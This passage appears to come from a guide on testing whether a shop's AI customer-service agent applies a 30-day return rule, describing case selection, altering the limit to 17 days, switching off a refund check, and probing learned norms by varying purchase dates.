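Choosing better cases takes much less work. Most return requests arrive within a few days of purchase, when the limit makes no difference. On day 41, the agent may refuse even without a rule, because 30-day limits are common in its training data. The most useful cases are undamaged items on days 15 to 30, when the new policy requires a refusal but the agent would usually give a refund out of habit. If the agent makes 8 wrong refunds in 200 such cases with the rule and 150 without it, the rule's effect is obvious.

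The shop can also change the number instead of deleting the rule. If a test version sets the limit at 17 days, which the agent is unlikely to have learned anywhere else, the agent should start refusing returns on day 18. Changing the number also helps when the limit appears twice, for example in rule 12 and on the returns page. Deleting one copy may change nothing because the agent still has the other, but changing the number in one copy can show which one the agent follows.

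To test a hard check, the manager switches off `may_refund` in the test system and counts the wrong payments the agent would have made without it. To test a rule used in training, the shop would have to train a second model without the rule, with everything else the same. Two training runs can differ by chance, so one model of each kind may not be enough. Gaebler and colleagues kept the prompts, candidate answers and training settings fixed when they changed a weight, but they ran each setting only once.

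If the norm exists only in the weights, the shop has no rule to delete. The closest test is to send the agent the same request many times, changing only the purchase date, and record how many days after purchase it starts refusing. If that number varies between 26 and 35 depending on how politely the customer writes, the agent has learned to refuse after about a month rather than to apply a 30-day limit.
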